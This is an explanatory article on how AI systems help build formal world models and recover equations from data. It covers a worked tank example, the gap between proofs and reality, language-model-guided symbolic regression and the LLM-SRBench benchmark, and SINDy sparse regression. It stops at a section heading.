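# AI-assisted construction of formal world models

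## What a formal world model is and what it means to prove something about one

A world model describes how a system changes over time and responds to actions. A formal world model is written in a language with exact rules, such as equations or computer code, so that anyone can compute its consequences or prove statements about them. Examples include Newton's laws applied to the planets and a program that simulates a disease outbreak.

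People have written most such models by hand, but AI systems now write them too, using measurements, published papers and experiments. Many of these systems are language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. This training lets them produce mathematics and code as well as prose.

AI assistance is appealing partly because building models by hand is slow and requires scarce experts. Li, Fox and Goodman (2024), in *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models*, give the example of modelling blood glucose in type 1 diabetes. The modeller has to know how glucose behaves under laboratory conditions and how to handle noisy and missing readings from real patients, and has to work closely with clinicians so that the model agrees with human physiology.

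The other motive is proof. Nobody can show that a thermostat's code keeps a boiler safe by studying the code alone, because the code does not describe how the boiler behaves. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make the same point about AI systems in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They hope to verify AI systems against formal world models, and point out that without a world model one can only prove things about a system's outputs, while people mostly care about the outcomes. They also doubt that anyone could write a sufficiently accurate model of an economy or an ecosystem entirely by hand.

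### One tank, written three ways

A tank of liquid sits in a room at 20 °C. A heater warms the liquid by 6 °C per minute. The liquid also loses heat to the room, which cools it at a rate per minute of one tenth of the difference between its temperature and the room's.

The temperature, T, is the state: what one needs to know about the tank now in order to work out what it does next. The numbers 6, 0.1 and 20 are parameters, which stay fixed while the system runs. The rule that turns the present state into the next one is the dynamics. Switching the heater off would be an action. As an equation, with the heater on:

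dT/dt = 6 − 0.1(T − 20)

The left side is the rate at which the temperature changes. This is a differential equation, meaning that it relates a quantity to its own rate of change. The tank warms by 6 °C per minute at 20 °C and by 3 °C per minute at 50 °C. The steady state is 80 °C, where gain and loss cancel.

The same tank as a simulator, a program that runs the model forward from a starting state:

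```
T = 20
repeat every minute:
    T = T + 6 - 0.1 * (T - 20)
```

This prints 26, then 31.4, then about 36.3. The exact solution of the equation gives 25.7 after the first minute, because the real rate falls continuously while the program holds it constant for a minute at a time. The gap is small here, but with fifteen-minute steps the program would jump from 20 °C to 110 °C, a temperature the equation never reaches. The equation and the program are therefore different models, and a proof about one needs further argument before it applies to the other.

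A probabilistic program makes random choices, and so defines a probability distribution over what someone might observe:

```
heating = random number near 6     (spread 0.5)
loss    = random number near 0.1   (spread 0.02)
T = 20
repeat every minute:
    T = T + heating - loss * (T - 20)
    reading = random number near T (spread 0.5)
```

Each run produces a different imaginary set of thermometer readings. The distributions in the first two lines are the prior, which is what the modeller believes about the constants before seeing data. The likelihood is the probability that the program assigns to the actual readings for one choice of constants. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the probabilities add to one gives the posterior, which is what the modeller should believe about the constants after seeing the data.

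Including uncertainty in the model changes what one can claim. If the two spreads are standard deviations of normal distributions, about half of all runs have a steady state above 80 °C, because the steady state is 20 plus heating divided by loss, and heating can be too high or loss too low. The tank itself has not changed, so whether chance appears is partly the modeller's choice. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) makes the same point with deterministic and probabilistic models of a pair of planets.

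### Prediction without visible rules

One could instead train a neural network on thermometer readings. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, which training sets so that the program's outputs match examples. The network might predict the tank's temperature very well, but none of its numbers is the heat loss, so an engineer who knows the heat loss has no number in the network to compare it with.

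Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, showed that a model can predict accurately without recovering the rules behind the data. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. On data not used in training, it predicted planetary positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one formula, the force depended on a mass but not on distance. A comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities yielded Newton's law every time.

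Neural networks can overcome this limit. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) got a transformer to form Newtonian force representations by replacing 7,000 bins with continuous coordinates, adding noise to the training examples, and restricting the network's view to the immediate past. When the network could see further back, it fitted ellipses, as Kepler had. But the researchers already knew which law to look for inside the network. Finding an unknown law would be much harder, which is the best reason for wanting the rules written out.

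A language model can act as the world model itself, by predicting the next state from the present state and an action, or it can write code that does so. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys both approaches. It cites results in which language models identified the correct next state more than 75% of the time but rarely got above 65% on whole procedures, because errors build up from step to step. Code gives the same answer on every run, and people can inspect it. But a person or an AI must write new code for each environment, and the environment must have rules that code can express.

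### A proof about the tank

Suppose the tank must never reach 80 °C. The claim to prove is that a tank starting below 80 °C stays below 80 °C.

Let g be the gap, 80 − T. Putting T = 80 − g into the equation gives

dg/dt = −0.1g, and so g(t) = g(0) · e^(−0.1t)

The exponential factor keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so a gap that starts positive stays positive, and the temperature stays below 80 °C. This proves the bound for every starting temperature below 80 °C and for all future time, which no number of simulator runs could do.

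Proofs about much larger systems often have this structure. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes them as having two parts: a rule and a function, called a certificate, that satisfies the rule. To show that a system stays inside a safe set, one looks for a certificate g that is positive throughout the set and remains positive after every move the dynamics allow. Certificates for complicated systems are too hard to guess, so Abate's group trains a neural network to propose one and then uses a solver to check it against the full model.

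Now suppose the liquid also undergoes a chemical reaction that the modeller did not know about, and that it adds 3 °C per minute. The real tank follows

dT/dt = 9 − 0.1(T − 20)

and heads for 110 °C. Starting from 20 °C it passes 80 °C after about eleven minutes, at which moment the original model puts it at 60 °C.

The proof is still valid, and a computer checking it would still accept it. Its conclusion is true of the model but false of the tank. Checking the proof again, or more strictly, cannot reveal the discrepancy because the reaction is not in the checker's input.

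In *The Limits of Correctness*, a 1985 paper for a symposium on accidental nuclear war, the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith starts from a false alarm in October 1960, when an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The designers had not foreseen that the rising moon would reflect the radar. Smith pictures a model between the computer and the world. Mathematical logic has a precise theory of how the program relates to the model, but not of how the model relates to the world. A proof that the warning software was correct would have relied on a model that left out the moon.

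Dalrymple and colleagues offer one way to discount a proof for the chance that its model is wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, they reason, then a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand per minute, a guarantee for the tank over a whole day falls to about 24%. But the proof does not provide a value for ε, and an omitted reaction makes the model wrong in every minute, so in that case ε is 1 and the bound is zero.

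### Real omissions

Chemical reactors have exploded because of reactions their designers did not account for. In November 2024, one burst at a caramel-colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky, and killed two workers. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) report *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026), a vent valve had stuck closed, the mixture grew hotter than usual, and the sugar in it began to decompose faster and faster, giving off heat and carbon dioxide. The staff did not know that sugar could do this. Nobody had sized the cooling or emergency relief system for it, and the relief system would have needed to be four times larger.

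Two details of the Louisville investigation bear on formal models, although no formal proof was involved there. First, staff told the CSB that the relief system copied that of an older reactor, and the plant had no document explaining the older design, so nobody could trace the assumption that had become the standard. Second, six other batches, probably of the same product, had stayed within normal temperature and pressure at the same stage. Only laboratory tests that pushed samples well past normal conditions showed how violent the reaction could become. Similarly, CSB's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) traces an earlier explosion, which killed four people in Florida while the company was making its 175th batch, to a runaway reaction that the company had not recognised.

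Researchers had proved that the four-way handshake and the encryption in WPA2, a Wi-Fi security protocol, were each secure. Nobody had proved that they were secure together, and in 2017 the KRACK attacks broke the combination. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* later presented the first model detailed enough to detect those attacks.

A thermometer could have revealed quite quickly that the model of the tank was missing a reaction. The model predicts a rise of 5.7 °C in the first minute from 20 °C, and the real tank rises by 8.6 °C. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) develops monitors that compare sensor readings with a verified model in this way while the system runs. This works if the discrepancy appears early enough to act on. In Louisville, the cooling water came on nine minutes before the rupture and could not keep up.

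### Propose, fit, test, revise

Modellers have a routine for finding errors in a model before anyone relies on it. They propose a structure, fit its constants to data, test the result, and revise the structure where it fails. Statisticians call this Box's Loop, after George Box, and most AI systems that write models now follow some form of it.

In the version by Li, Fox and Goodman, a language model (GPT-4 with vision) receives the data and a short description of what they measure, then proposes several probabilistic programs. For the tank, it might propose a program with constant heating and heat loss proportional to the temperature difference. PyMC, an ordinary statistics package, then fits each program by sampling from its posterior. Numerical software also scores the programs, for instance by estimating how well each would predict each observation if fitted to the others. In a second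 call, the language model receives the best programs, their scores and a summary of the data they would generate. It then writes a criticism in plain English. Comparing the generated data with the real data in this way is called a predictive check. The criticism and the best programs go into the next round of proposals.

The language model proposes the structure, which requires knowledge of the subject, and the numerical software calculates the constants. This makes the constants easier to trust, because they do not depend on a language model's ability to calculate. However, the fitting step cannot fix a bad proposal, because PyMC finds good constants for whatever structure it is given and never adds a term.

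The usual worry in testing is overfitting, where a model matches chance features of its data so closely that it predicts new data badly. A curve with twenty adjustable constants can pass exactly through twenty temperature readings and still predict an absurd value for the twenty-first. Held-out data can expose overfitting but are much less effective at exposing a missing mechanism. If the tank's reaction started only above 50 °C and every recorded run had stopped at 45 °C, a model that omitted the reaction would fit the held-out runs as well as it fit the others.

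Good readings may not reveal the reaction even when it runs all the time. Fitting the original structure to the real tank gives a heating rate of 9 °C per minute instead of 6, and the model then matches the tank perfectly. The refitted model correctly predicts the dangerous steady state of 110 °C, but it is wrong about the cause, because its heating rate for the heater includes heat that comes from the liquid. Someone would notice the error if they knew that the heater supplies only 6 °C per minute, or if they switched it off. The refitted model predicts that the tank would then cool to 20 °C, but the real tank would settle at 50 °C.

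Li, Fox and Goodman first restricted the loop to a fixed set of building blocks and compared it on six series of measurements with the Automatic Statistician, an earlier program that searches the same kind of space. The two performed about equally well overall, but the results varied between series. On airline passenger numbers, the loop's average error on held-out data was 0.07, against 0.19 for the Automatic Statistician. On Australian beer sales, it was 0.22 against 0.06. Without the restriction, the loop found programs that performed as well as ones written by human experts. GPT-4 is an old model by now, but the same division of labour is still in use. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) uses an adapted version of the loop as a baseline, with programs written in a different package, NumPyro.

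Automatic search for models is older than language models. Programs were recovering physical laws from data in the 2000s, but an expert first had to design the set of components a formula could contain and the procedure for combining them.

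## Equations from data: symbolic regression and LLM-SRBench

In symbolic regression, a program searches for a formula that fits a set of measurements, choosing both the formula's form and its constants. In ordinary regression, a person picks the form, such as a straight line, and the program finds only the constants. Leaving the form open makes the problem far harder, because the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length.

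In 1618 Johannes Kepler worked out by hand, from data, the relation between a planet's average distance from the Sun, a, and the time it takes to complete an orbit, T. With distances in multiples of the Earth's and times in years, the relation is T = a^1.5. The table compares it with a simpler formula, T = a, and with a six-term polynomial (a constant plus multiples of a, a², a³, a⁴ and a⁵) that exactly fits the data points for the six planets Kepler knew.

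| Planet | Distance a | Period T | T = a | T = a^1.5 | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 0.387 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 0.723 | 0.615 | 0.615 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 1.524 | 1.881 | 1.881 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 5.203 | 11.868 | 11.862 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.457 | 9.537 | 29.452 | 29.457 |
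| Uranus | 19.19 | 84.01 | 19.19 | 84.06 | about −600 |

The polynomial fits Kepler's six planets exactly, which is better than Kepler's formula does. But for Uranus, discovered in 1781, the polynomial predicts an orbital period of about minus 600 years, while Kepler's formula is off by less than 0.1%.

### How the search works

A program stores each formula as a tree. The tree for a^1.5 has three nodes, with the operation "raise to a power" at the top and a and 1.5 below it. The tree for T = a has one node. The tree for the polynomial, written out term by term, has 29.

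Many symbolic regression programs evolve a population of such trees. They start with random formulas, score each one against the data, keep the better ones and make altered copies of them. Mutation changes one part of a tree, for instance by turning a + a into a × a. Recombination replaces a branch of one tree with a branch from another. Suppose the population contains a × a, which gives Saturn a period of 91 years, and √a + 2, which gives it 5. Both are badly wrong, but replacing one a in the first formula with √a from the second produces a × √a, which is Kepler's law.

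Random changes are a poor way to find constants, so a numerical optimiser usually fits them. Given a form such as T = c · a^p, it adjusts c and p until the error stops falling. For Kepler's six planets, fitted on a logarithmic scale, the best p is 1.4997, which someone still has to interpret as 1.5.

The program also needs a way to choose between short and long formulas, since a longer one can almost always fit a little better. The usual solution is to plot the lowest error at each level of complexity. For the planets, the error falls from as much as 68% at one node to about 0.1% at three nodes, and another 26 nodes remove only the remaining 0.1%. A steep drop followed by a long flat stretch is a good reason to stop at the bend, but noisy data or a system with many small real effects may produce a curve with no clear bend.

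Pat Langley's program BACON had rediscovered Kepler's law by 1981, using hand-written rules to look for combinations of variables that stay constant. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson described in *Science* a program that evolved formulas from recordings of moving pendulums and found conserved quantities such as energy. AI Feynman, which Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published in 2020, used a neural network to find symmetries that let it split a problem into smaller ones. It recovered all 100 equations in a collection from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, and the collection became a standard test.

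Scientists often use PySR for symbolic regression. Cranmer (2023) presented this open-source library in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*. PySR works on several populations of formulas at once, repeatedly evolving, simplifying and optimising them. It works from the numbers alone, so if one column holds the positions of a weight on a spring, PySR uses no knowledge of how springs behave.

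### Letting a language model write the formulas

LLM-SR, a program from 2024, replaces random mutation with a language model. The model reads a description of the problem and the names of the variables, then writes a formula as a short piece of Python with blanks for the constants. Researchers call this a skeleton. For a weight on a spring, it might write:

```
def acceleration(x, v, c):
    return -c[0]*x - c[1]*v - c[2]*x**3
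```

Here x is the position, v is the velocity and c holds the blanks. An optimiser fills in the blanks and scores the result, and the best skeletons go back into the prompt as examples for the next attempt. LLM-SR runs several populations of skeletons side by side. The work is divided in the same way as in Li, Fox and Goodman's loop.

Because a language model was trained on text about springs, its first attempt will probably include the spring's pull and the friction, while a random search might need thousands of attempts. A language model can also guide an older program instead of replacing it. *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (2026) uses language models to choose which variables and operations PySR may use and to suggest starting formulas, while leaving PySR's own algorithm unchanged.

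But this knowledge makes the results hard to interpret. A language model given columns labelled "distance from the Sun" and "orbital period" can write down Kepler's law without using the data. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this on the Feynman equations. When a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, was asked for formulas, its error dropped suddenly within the first few attempts, which looks more like recall than gradual search. *InsightSR* (2026) reports that a system guided by a language model recovered 95% of the Feynman equations exactly, but this result could reflect good search, good recall or both.

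### Building problems that nobody can recite

LLM-SRBench contains 239 problems meant to prevent models from reciting memorized equations. The researchers made 111 of them, a set called LSR-Transform, by solving Feynman equations for a different variable. For example, Newton's law of gravitation normally gives the force between two masses. Solved for the distance between them, it becomes r = √(G·m₁·m₂/F), a form that few textbooks print. The researchers discarded rewritten problems that a language model could solve without data, and kept the formulas about as complex as the originals.

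On average, the methods Shojaee and colleagues tested scored much lower on equations rewritten in unfamiliar forms than on the originals. There was still a gap between formulas of equal complexity, even among the simplest ones. This supports the idea that memory had been helping, but some of the gap may arise because solving for a different variable often introduces square roots and divisions that are awkward to fit.

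The other 128 problems form LSR-Synth, and their formulas contain invented terms. GPT-4o listed familiar terms for a scientific problem, then made up unfamiliar ones to go with them. In a chemical reaction where A is the concentration of a substance, a familiar term for the rate of change is −kA². An invented one is kA²/(1 + βA⁴), which behaves like A² at low concentrations and fades away at high ones. The researchers checked that a computer could solve each equation, had GPT-4o judge whether it was new, and asked two experts whether it was plausible. The problems cover chemistry, biology, physics and materials science. (A later copy of the data has 129 of them, so counts differ slightly between papers.)

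As a control, the researchers asked language models for formulas without giving them any data. The best of them got 7% of the rewritten equations right and under 5% in every field of LSR-Synth, so models can solve few of the benchmark's problems from memory alone. However, the control does not rule out that a model given data remembers the textbook law, solves it for the variable in question, and uses the data only to confirm the answer.

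### Close predictions from the wrong formula

LLM-SRBench scores a formula in two ways. Numerical accuracy measures how close its predictions are to the true values, and the original tests counted a problem as solved if every prediction came within 10%. Symbolic accuracy measures whether the formula matches the correct one. The same formula can be written in different ways, such as a × √a and a^1.5, so the tests used GPT-4o to compare the two formulas, with their constants removed. Two of the researchers checked 130 of these comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 94.6%.

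The first results, from 2025, come from models that are now very old. LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini had the best symbolic score on the rewritten equations, 31.5%. On LSR-Synth, the best scores ranged from 9.9% in physics to 28.1% in materials science. The paper's introduction gives 28.1% as the result for all of LSR-Synth, which overstates how well the methods did.

Accurate predictions were often much more common than correct formulas. On the materials problems, LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini predicted accurately in 88% of cases and found the right formula in 20%. On the rewritten equations, another method, LaSR, predicted accurately in 50% of cases and found the right formula in 6%.

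This can happen with a pendulum, for example. Gravity pulls it back with a force proportional to the sine of its angle, θ. For swings of up to 0.5 radians, or about 29°, the formula θ − θ³/6 matches the sine to within 0.06%. Anyone who films only gentle swings will have trouble telling the two apart, however many swings they hold back for testing. At 3 radians, with the pendulum nearly upside down, the sine is 0.14 but the formula gives −1.5, so the predicted force is about ten times too strong and points the wrong way.

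This is why the benchmark has a second set of test data for LSR-Synth, from outside the range used in fitting. Every method did worse on these data. Methods with higher symbolic accuracy also tended to predict better outside the range, so the two measures partly agree. Out-of-range data are the more useful check in practice, because a scientist looking for an unknown law has no correct formula to compare with. But this check requires measurements outside the range, and scientists often want a formula because those measurements would be dangerous or expensive to take.

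A formula can lose much of its accuracy outside the range of its training data. *A-SR* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results on four problems introduced with LLM-SR. On one oscillator, PySR's formula left 0.09% of the variation unexplained inside the range and 31% outside it. On the growth of *E. coli* bacteria, the unexplained share rose from 3.8% to 101%, which is slightly worse than always predicting the average. With LLM-SR, it rose only from 2.1% to 2.6% on the bacteria. This is decent evidence that a language model's background knowledge can lead to formulas that stay more accurate outside the range, at least on problems that LLM-SR's developers chose.

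Some bad formulas can be detected without new measurements. In *From Score to Diagnosis*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) refit the constants of each skeleton on random resamples of the data and compare the height, slope and roughness of the resulting curves in small neighbourhoods. If the curves disagree, the skeleton probably has too many terms. For Kepler's planets, changing Mercury's period by a thousandth of a year (about nine hours) moves the polynomial's prediction for Uranus by 78 years, compared with about a tenth of a year for a fitted power law. But the test would miss the problem with the pendulum's θ − θ³/6, because refitting it on more data from gentle swings gives almost the same curve every time.

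Recovering the right formula is a demanding standard, but meeting it may still leave the mechanism unknown. Kepler found his laws of planetary motion without a theory of gravity.

### Scores in 2026

Scores have risen quickly since then. InsightSR made accurate predictions for 80% of the rewritten equations, up from a best of 50% in 2025. *AutoSR* (2026) reports recovering a correct form of all six rewritten equations it tried, in 6 to 16 minutes each. Six selected problems are too few to estimate a success rate, and the results can't be compared with older ones problem by problem because LLM-SRBench's developers published only totals.

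Better coordination can also help small models. Zhao and colleagues give one language model four roles, such as proposing new terms or simplifying old ones, and choose between them according to how the search is going. With Llama-3.1-8B, their method predicted 48% of LSR-Synth problems to within 1%, compared with 26% for the best earlier method. These figures average results on training and validation data, so they are little evidence of accuracy outside the range of that data.

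SRHarness, a system from Tsinghua University, has the highest symbolic score on the rewritten equations. It recovered 93.69% of them using DeepSeek-v4-flash, according to *清华大学AI4S研究新进展* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. That is 104 of the 111 equations in LSR-Transform. An earlier agent, SR-Scientist, recovered 62.16%. For the problems with invented terms, the article gives only numerical accuracy. On those, SRHarness predicted accurately outside the range of the data in 78% of the physics problems and 96% of the materials problems, with the other two fields in between.

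SRHarness supplies standard tools for analysing data, fitting constants and searching for formulas, but does not prescribe a search strategy. It keeps a permanent record of every candidate and the evidence for it, because an agent can easily lose track of what it has already tried in a long conversation. It also manages when to continue, branch or restart the search.

To test for recitation, the Tsinghua researchers also removed the scientific background and meaningful variable names from the rewritten equations, so that a mass or a distance became an anonymous symbol. SRHarness then recovered 72.97% of them. Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, recovered 20.72% with the same DeepSeek model and 68.47% with GPT-5.5. Improving the software around the model therefore helped about as much here as using a better model, with each raising recovery by roughly 50 percentage points.

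SRHarness solved a net 23 fewer equations without the variable names, and SR-Scientist fell further, from 62.16% to 39.64%. Not all of these losses reflect recitation, because names also support legitimate reasoning. A physicist who knows that one variable is a mass and another a speed can discard formulas in which the units do not match. The test gives a rough upper limit on how much the names contributed, but it does not separate knowledge from memory. SRHarness's 72.97% without names is still impressive, since those answers had to come mostly from the numbers.

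In further tests, the researchers removed parts of SRHarness. Replacing the agent's standard tools with only a code executor cut recovery on the anonymous equations from 79.28% to 67.57%. In two other tests, showing the agent only the best formula so far and restarting too often each cut recovery from 74.47% to 66.67%. Neither starting figure matches the headline 72.97%, and the article does not explain why, so these comparisons are only a rough guide to how much each part contributes.

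### A library that covers most of the invented terms

The problems in LSR-Synth seem harder to solve by reciting a memorized formula, because nobody could have published their formulas beforehand. *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth* (Yao, Yin and colleagues, July 2026) argues that this novelty does not make them a test of scientific knowledge, because a new formula can consist entirely of standard parts. If a program with no knowledge of science can find the formula by combining those parts, a language model's success on the same problem does not show that it needed its scientific knowledge.

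To test this, they built a deliberately simple search. Its library contains powers, square roots, sines, cosines, exponentials and logarithms of each variable, and some products of variables. The library has 10 terms for a problem with one variable and 60 for a problem with three. The search does not use the variables' meanings. It starts with the variables themselves. In each round, it tries adding each term in the library, refitting all the constants each time, and keeps the term that reduces the error most. It stops after five rounds, or sooner if no term reduces the error much.

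This search predicted 77.7% of the problems to within 1% and found the right formula for 19.8%. The best published figures Yao and colleagues could find were 63.6% and 7.8%, both from SR-Scientist, which uses a language model. They then had a language model suggest terms and compared the library's terms, the language model's terms and both together, using the same data and fitting procedure for each. They repeated the comparison with a weaker library of only powers and products.

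| Source of terms | Within 1%, inside the range | Near-exact inside and outside | Right formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full library | 77.7% | 39.5% | 19.8% |
| Language model, names shown | 49.8% | 13.8% | 8.1% |
| Language model, names hidden | 41.1% | 6.6% | 2.7% |
| Full library and language model, names shown | 77.3% | 39.3% | 18.8% |
| Weak library | 27.5% | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| Weak library and language model, names shown | 58.1% | 16.7% | 10.1% |

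Adding the language model's suggestions to the full library made almost no difference, because the library already contained most of the useful ones. Over four runs of all 129 problems, the language model's terms led to accurate predictions 257 times, and the library alone had succeeded in 254 of those cases. With the weak library, the suggestions more than doubled the number of accurate predictions. The suggestions were more useful when the prompt included the names.

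The comparison with published systems is less fair than it looks. The simple search builds formulas by adding terms, and LSR-Synth's formulas are largely sums of terms, so the method suits the test unusually well. Yao and colleagues point out that the computing budgets and search methods differ, and they do not claim that their search is better in general. Their language model also suggested only 14 terms per run and could not revise them after seeing the fit, whereas LLM-SR depends on revision. On the strictest measure, the overlap was much smaller, and the language model found the right formula 26 times when the library had not.

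Still, the main argument seems right. A high score on LSR-Synth shows that a system can fit formulas it has never seen, but showing that scientific knowledge played a part requires a comparison with something like this library. SRHarness has more recent numerical results on LSR-Synth that are well above the library's, at 95.5% inside the range and 92.4% outside with a newer DeepSeek model. The article does not give the error tolerance, so the size of the lead is unclear. The criticism does not apply to the symbolic score of 93.69%, which comes from the rewritten equations, where the concern is memorization.

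The score also depends heavily on the choice of measure. The full library's formulas are the same in all three columns of the table, but their score falls from 77.7% to 19.8%. The invented term kA²/(1 + βA⁴) helps to explain this. Nothing in the library as Yao and colleagues describe it has that shape, but a sum of a few powers and exponentials could imitate it closely over a limited range of concentrations. The strict scoring of formulas may also account for some of the drop, because another language model compared each formula with the correct one ten times and a single "no" counted as failure.

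Some of the formulas may be nearly impossible to recover from the data provided. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) tests its system only on the twelve LSR-Synth problems that have medium complexity, informative out-of-range data, and no term that can be removed without noticeably worsening the fit. The complexity requirement alone should leave at least half of the set, so around fifty problems must have failed one or both of the other two requirements. When a term barely affects the measurements, a formula without it fits almost equally well, so a search that favors short formulas is likely to leave it out.

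## Differential equations from measurements: SINDy

A free-form search for formulas is slow because there are so many to try. The search becomes much smaller if a person can list the terms that might appear in the equation. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015) used this idea in *Discovering governing equations from data* to recover differential equations, like the one for the tank, from measurements of a system over time. Their method is called SINDy, short for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics.

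SINDy uses sparse regression, which fits data with as few terms as possible from a fixed list, called a library. The library might contain a constant, the state variables, their squares and products, and some sines and cosines. The simple search by Yao and colleagues also chose terms from a library, but added them one at a time. SINDy starts with all the terms, deletes those with small coefficients and refits the rest.

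In matrix form, the equation to solve is

dX/dt = Θ(X)Ξ

Each row of X is the state of the system at one moment. Each column of Θ(X) is one library term, evaluated at all those moments. Ξ contains the unknown coefficients, with one column for each state variable. Least squares finds the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared errors.

### Three measurements by hand

Suppose a population grows according to dx/dt = x − x², where x is its size as a fraction of the most its environment can support. A biologist who does not know this law measures the growth rate at three sizes, with small errors, and chooses 1, x and x² as the library.

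| 1 | x | x² | Measured dx/dt | True dx/dt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

The first three columns are Θ(X). Let a be the coefficient of x and b the coefficient of x². Subtracting the first row from the second gives 0.3a + 0.21b = 0.08, and subtracting the second from the third gives 0.3a + 0.39b = −0.10. So b is −1, a is about 0.967, and the constant is about 0.017:

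dx/dt = 0.017 + 0.967x − x²

This fits all three measurements exactly, but the constant comes from the measurement errors. It would make a population of zero start to grow. A threshold of 0.1 deletes it, and refitting the other two terms gives

dx/dt = 1.04x − 1.07x²

Both coefficients are above the threshold, so SINDy stops. It has found the right terms, although the coefficients are slightly further from the true values than in the first fit.

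The result depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.98, SINDy would also delete the x term, refit x² alone, get a coefficient of 0.35, delete that too, and return dx/dt = 0. The result also depends on the units. If the biologist recorded the population as a percentage, the true law would be dx/dt = x − 0.01x². A threshold of 0.1 would then delete the x² term and keep the false constant, which has grown to 1.67. After two more refits, SINDy would return dx/dt = 19, meaning steady growth forever. *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications* (2026) recommends rescaling the columns of the library when their sizes differ greatly, which prevents this mistake. To choose the threshold, Brunton and colleagues suggest using held-out data and looking for the bend in the curve of error against number of terms.

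### The Lorenz system and the wake of a cylinder

The best-known test in the original paper uses the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)
dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The Lorenz system is chaotic, so tiny differences in the starting state soon produce very different paths. Brunton and colleagues simulated it for 100 units of time and recorded the state every 0.001 units. Their library had every product of x, y and z up to the fifth order, which makes 56 terms for each equation. Only seven of the 168 possible coefficients across the three equations should be nonzero.

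With random noise of size 1 added to the derivatives, SINDy selected exactly those seven terms. It estimated the coefficients in the first equation as −9.9996 and 9.9998, where the true values are −10 and 10, and estimated another coefficient as 27.998, where the true value is 28. The researchers report errors of at most 0.03%. They varied the noise from 0.0001 to 10, and SINDy still found equations of the right form at 10.

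The test was easier than these noise levels suggest. The noise affected only the derivatives, so SINDy had the exact states, and it had about 100,000 samples over which the errors could average out. In a real experiment, the derivatives usually have to be calculated from noisy readings. If two readings taken 0.001 time units apart are each off by 0.01, the slope between them can be off by 20. The paper includes a more realistic test, with noise in the readings, on the Hopf normal form, a standard model of how oscillations begin. SINDy again found the right terms, but the coefficients of the cubic terms were off by almost 8%.

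The other main test was a fluid flowing past a cylinder, which sheds vortices from alternate sides. The equations of fluid motion are quadratic, yet the onset of shedding seemed to follow a cubic law, and experts took about 15 years to explain why. Brunton and colleagues simulated the flow at a Reynolds number of 100, where shedding is regular, and added no noise. Each snapshot contained 292,500 numbers, which they compressed to three: x and y for the vortex pattern, and z for the change in the average flow. The main terms SINDy recovered were

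dx/dt ≈ −1.02y
dy/dt ≈ 1.03x
dz/dt ≈ −0.30z + 0.0011x² + 0.0009y²

The first two equations describe a regular oscillation, and the third describes how the vortices alter the average flow. All the terms SINDy kept were quadratic or simpler, as the physics requires. But the recovered equations matched the accepted model only loosely, and the one for x contains an extra term, −0.0019yz.

The paper presents this as a discovery that took experts nearly 30 years, which overstates SINDy's contribution. The researchers supplied the coordinate z themselves, taking it from the 2003 work that had resolved the puzzle. The result also depended on including runs that began away from regular shedding. Without them, SINDy returned a cubic model. During regular shedding z stays close to x² + y², so xz and x(x² + y²) are nearly equal in every measurement, and both equations fit the data.

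### Noise and unstable choices

Weak-form methods avoid estimating derivatives from noisy readings. The modeller picks a smooth function φ that is zero at both ends of a time window, multiplies both sides of the equation by it, and integrates over the window. Integration by parts then gives

∫ φ (dx/dt) dt = −∫ (dφ/dt) x dt

The right side needs only the readings of x and the slope of φ, which is known exactly. Random errors in the readings tend to cancel in the integral. The method has worked outside simulations. The review in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Unknown Partial Differential Equations* describes how Schmid and colleagues used it on laser measurements of beam-like structures.

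*AutoSINDy* (Basiri and Nicholson, 2026) measures how much this helps. The paper compares several methods on six simulated systems, with noise of up to 20% of each variable's standard deviation. A run passed if the model predicted the derivatives on a new, noise-free trajectory with an R² above 0.99. When both methods used the same specially built library, 67.5% of weak-form runs passed at the highest noise level, and no ordinary SINDy runs did. But with a large general-purpose library, only 1.7% of weak-form runs passed, so handling noise better is of little use if the library is poor.

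Noise can also make the selection of terms so unstable that removing a few readings changes it. *Ensemble-SINDy*, a 2022 paper by Urban Fasel and colleagues, deals with this by fitting many models to random subsets of the data. The fraction of models that include a term estimates how likely the term is to belong in the final equation, and the method drops terms with low fractions. This works well for detecting terms that only a few readings support, but it cannot detect an error that every subset shares.

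### Space, hidden variables and coordinates

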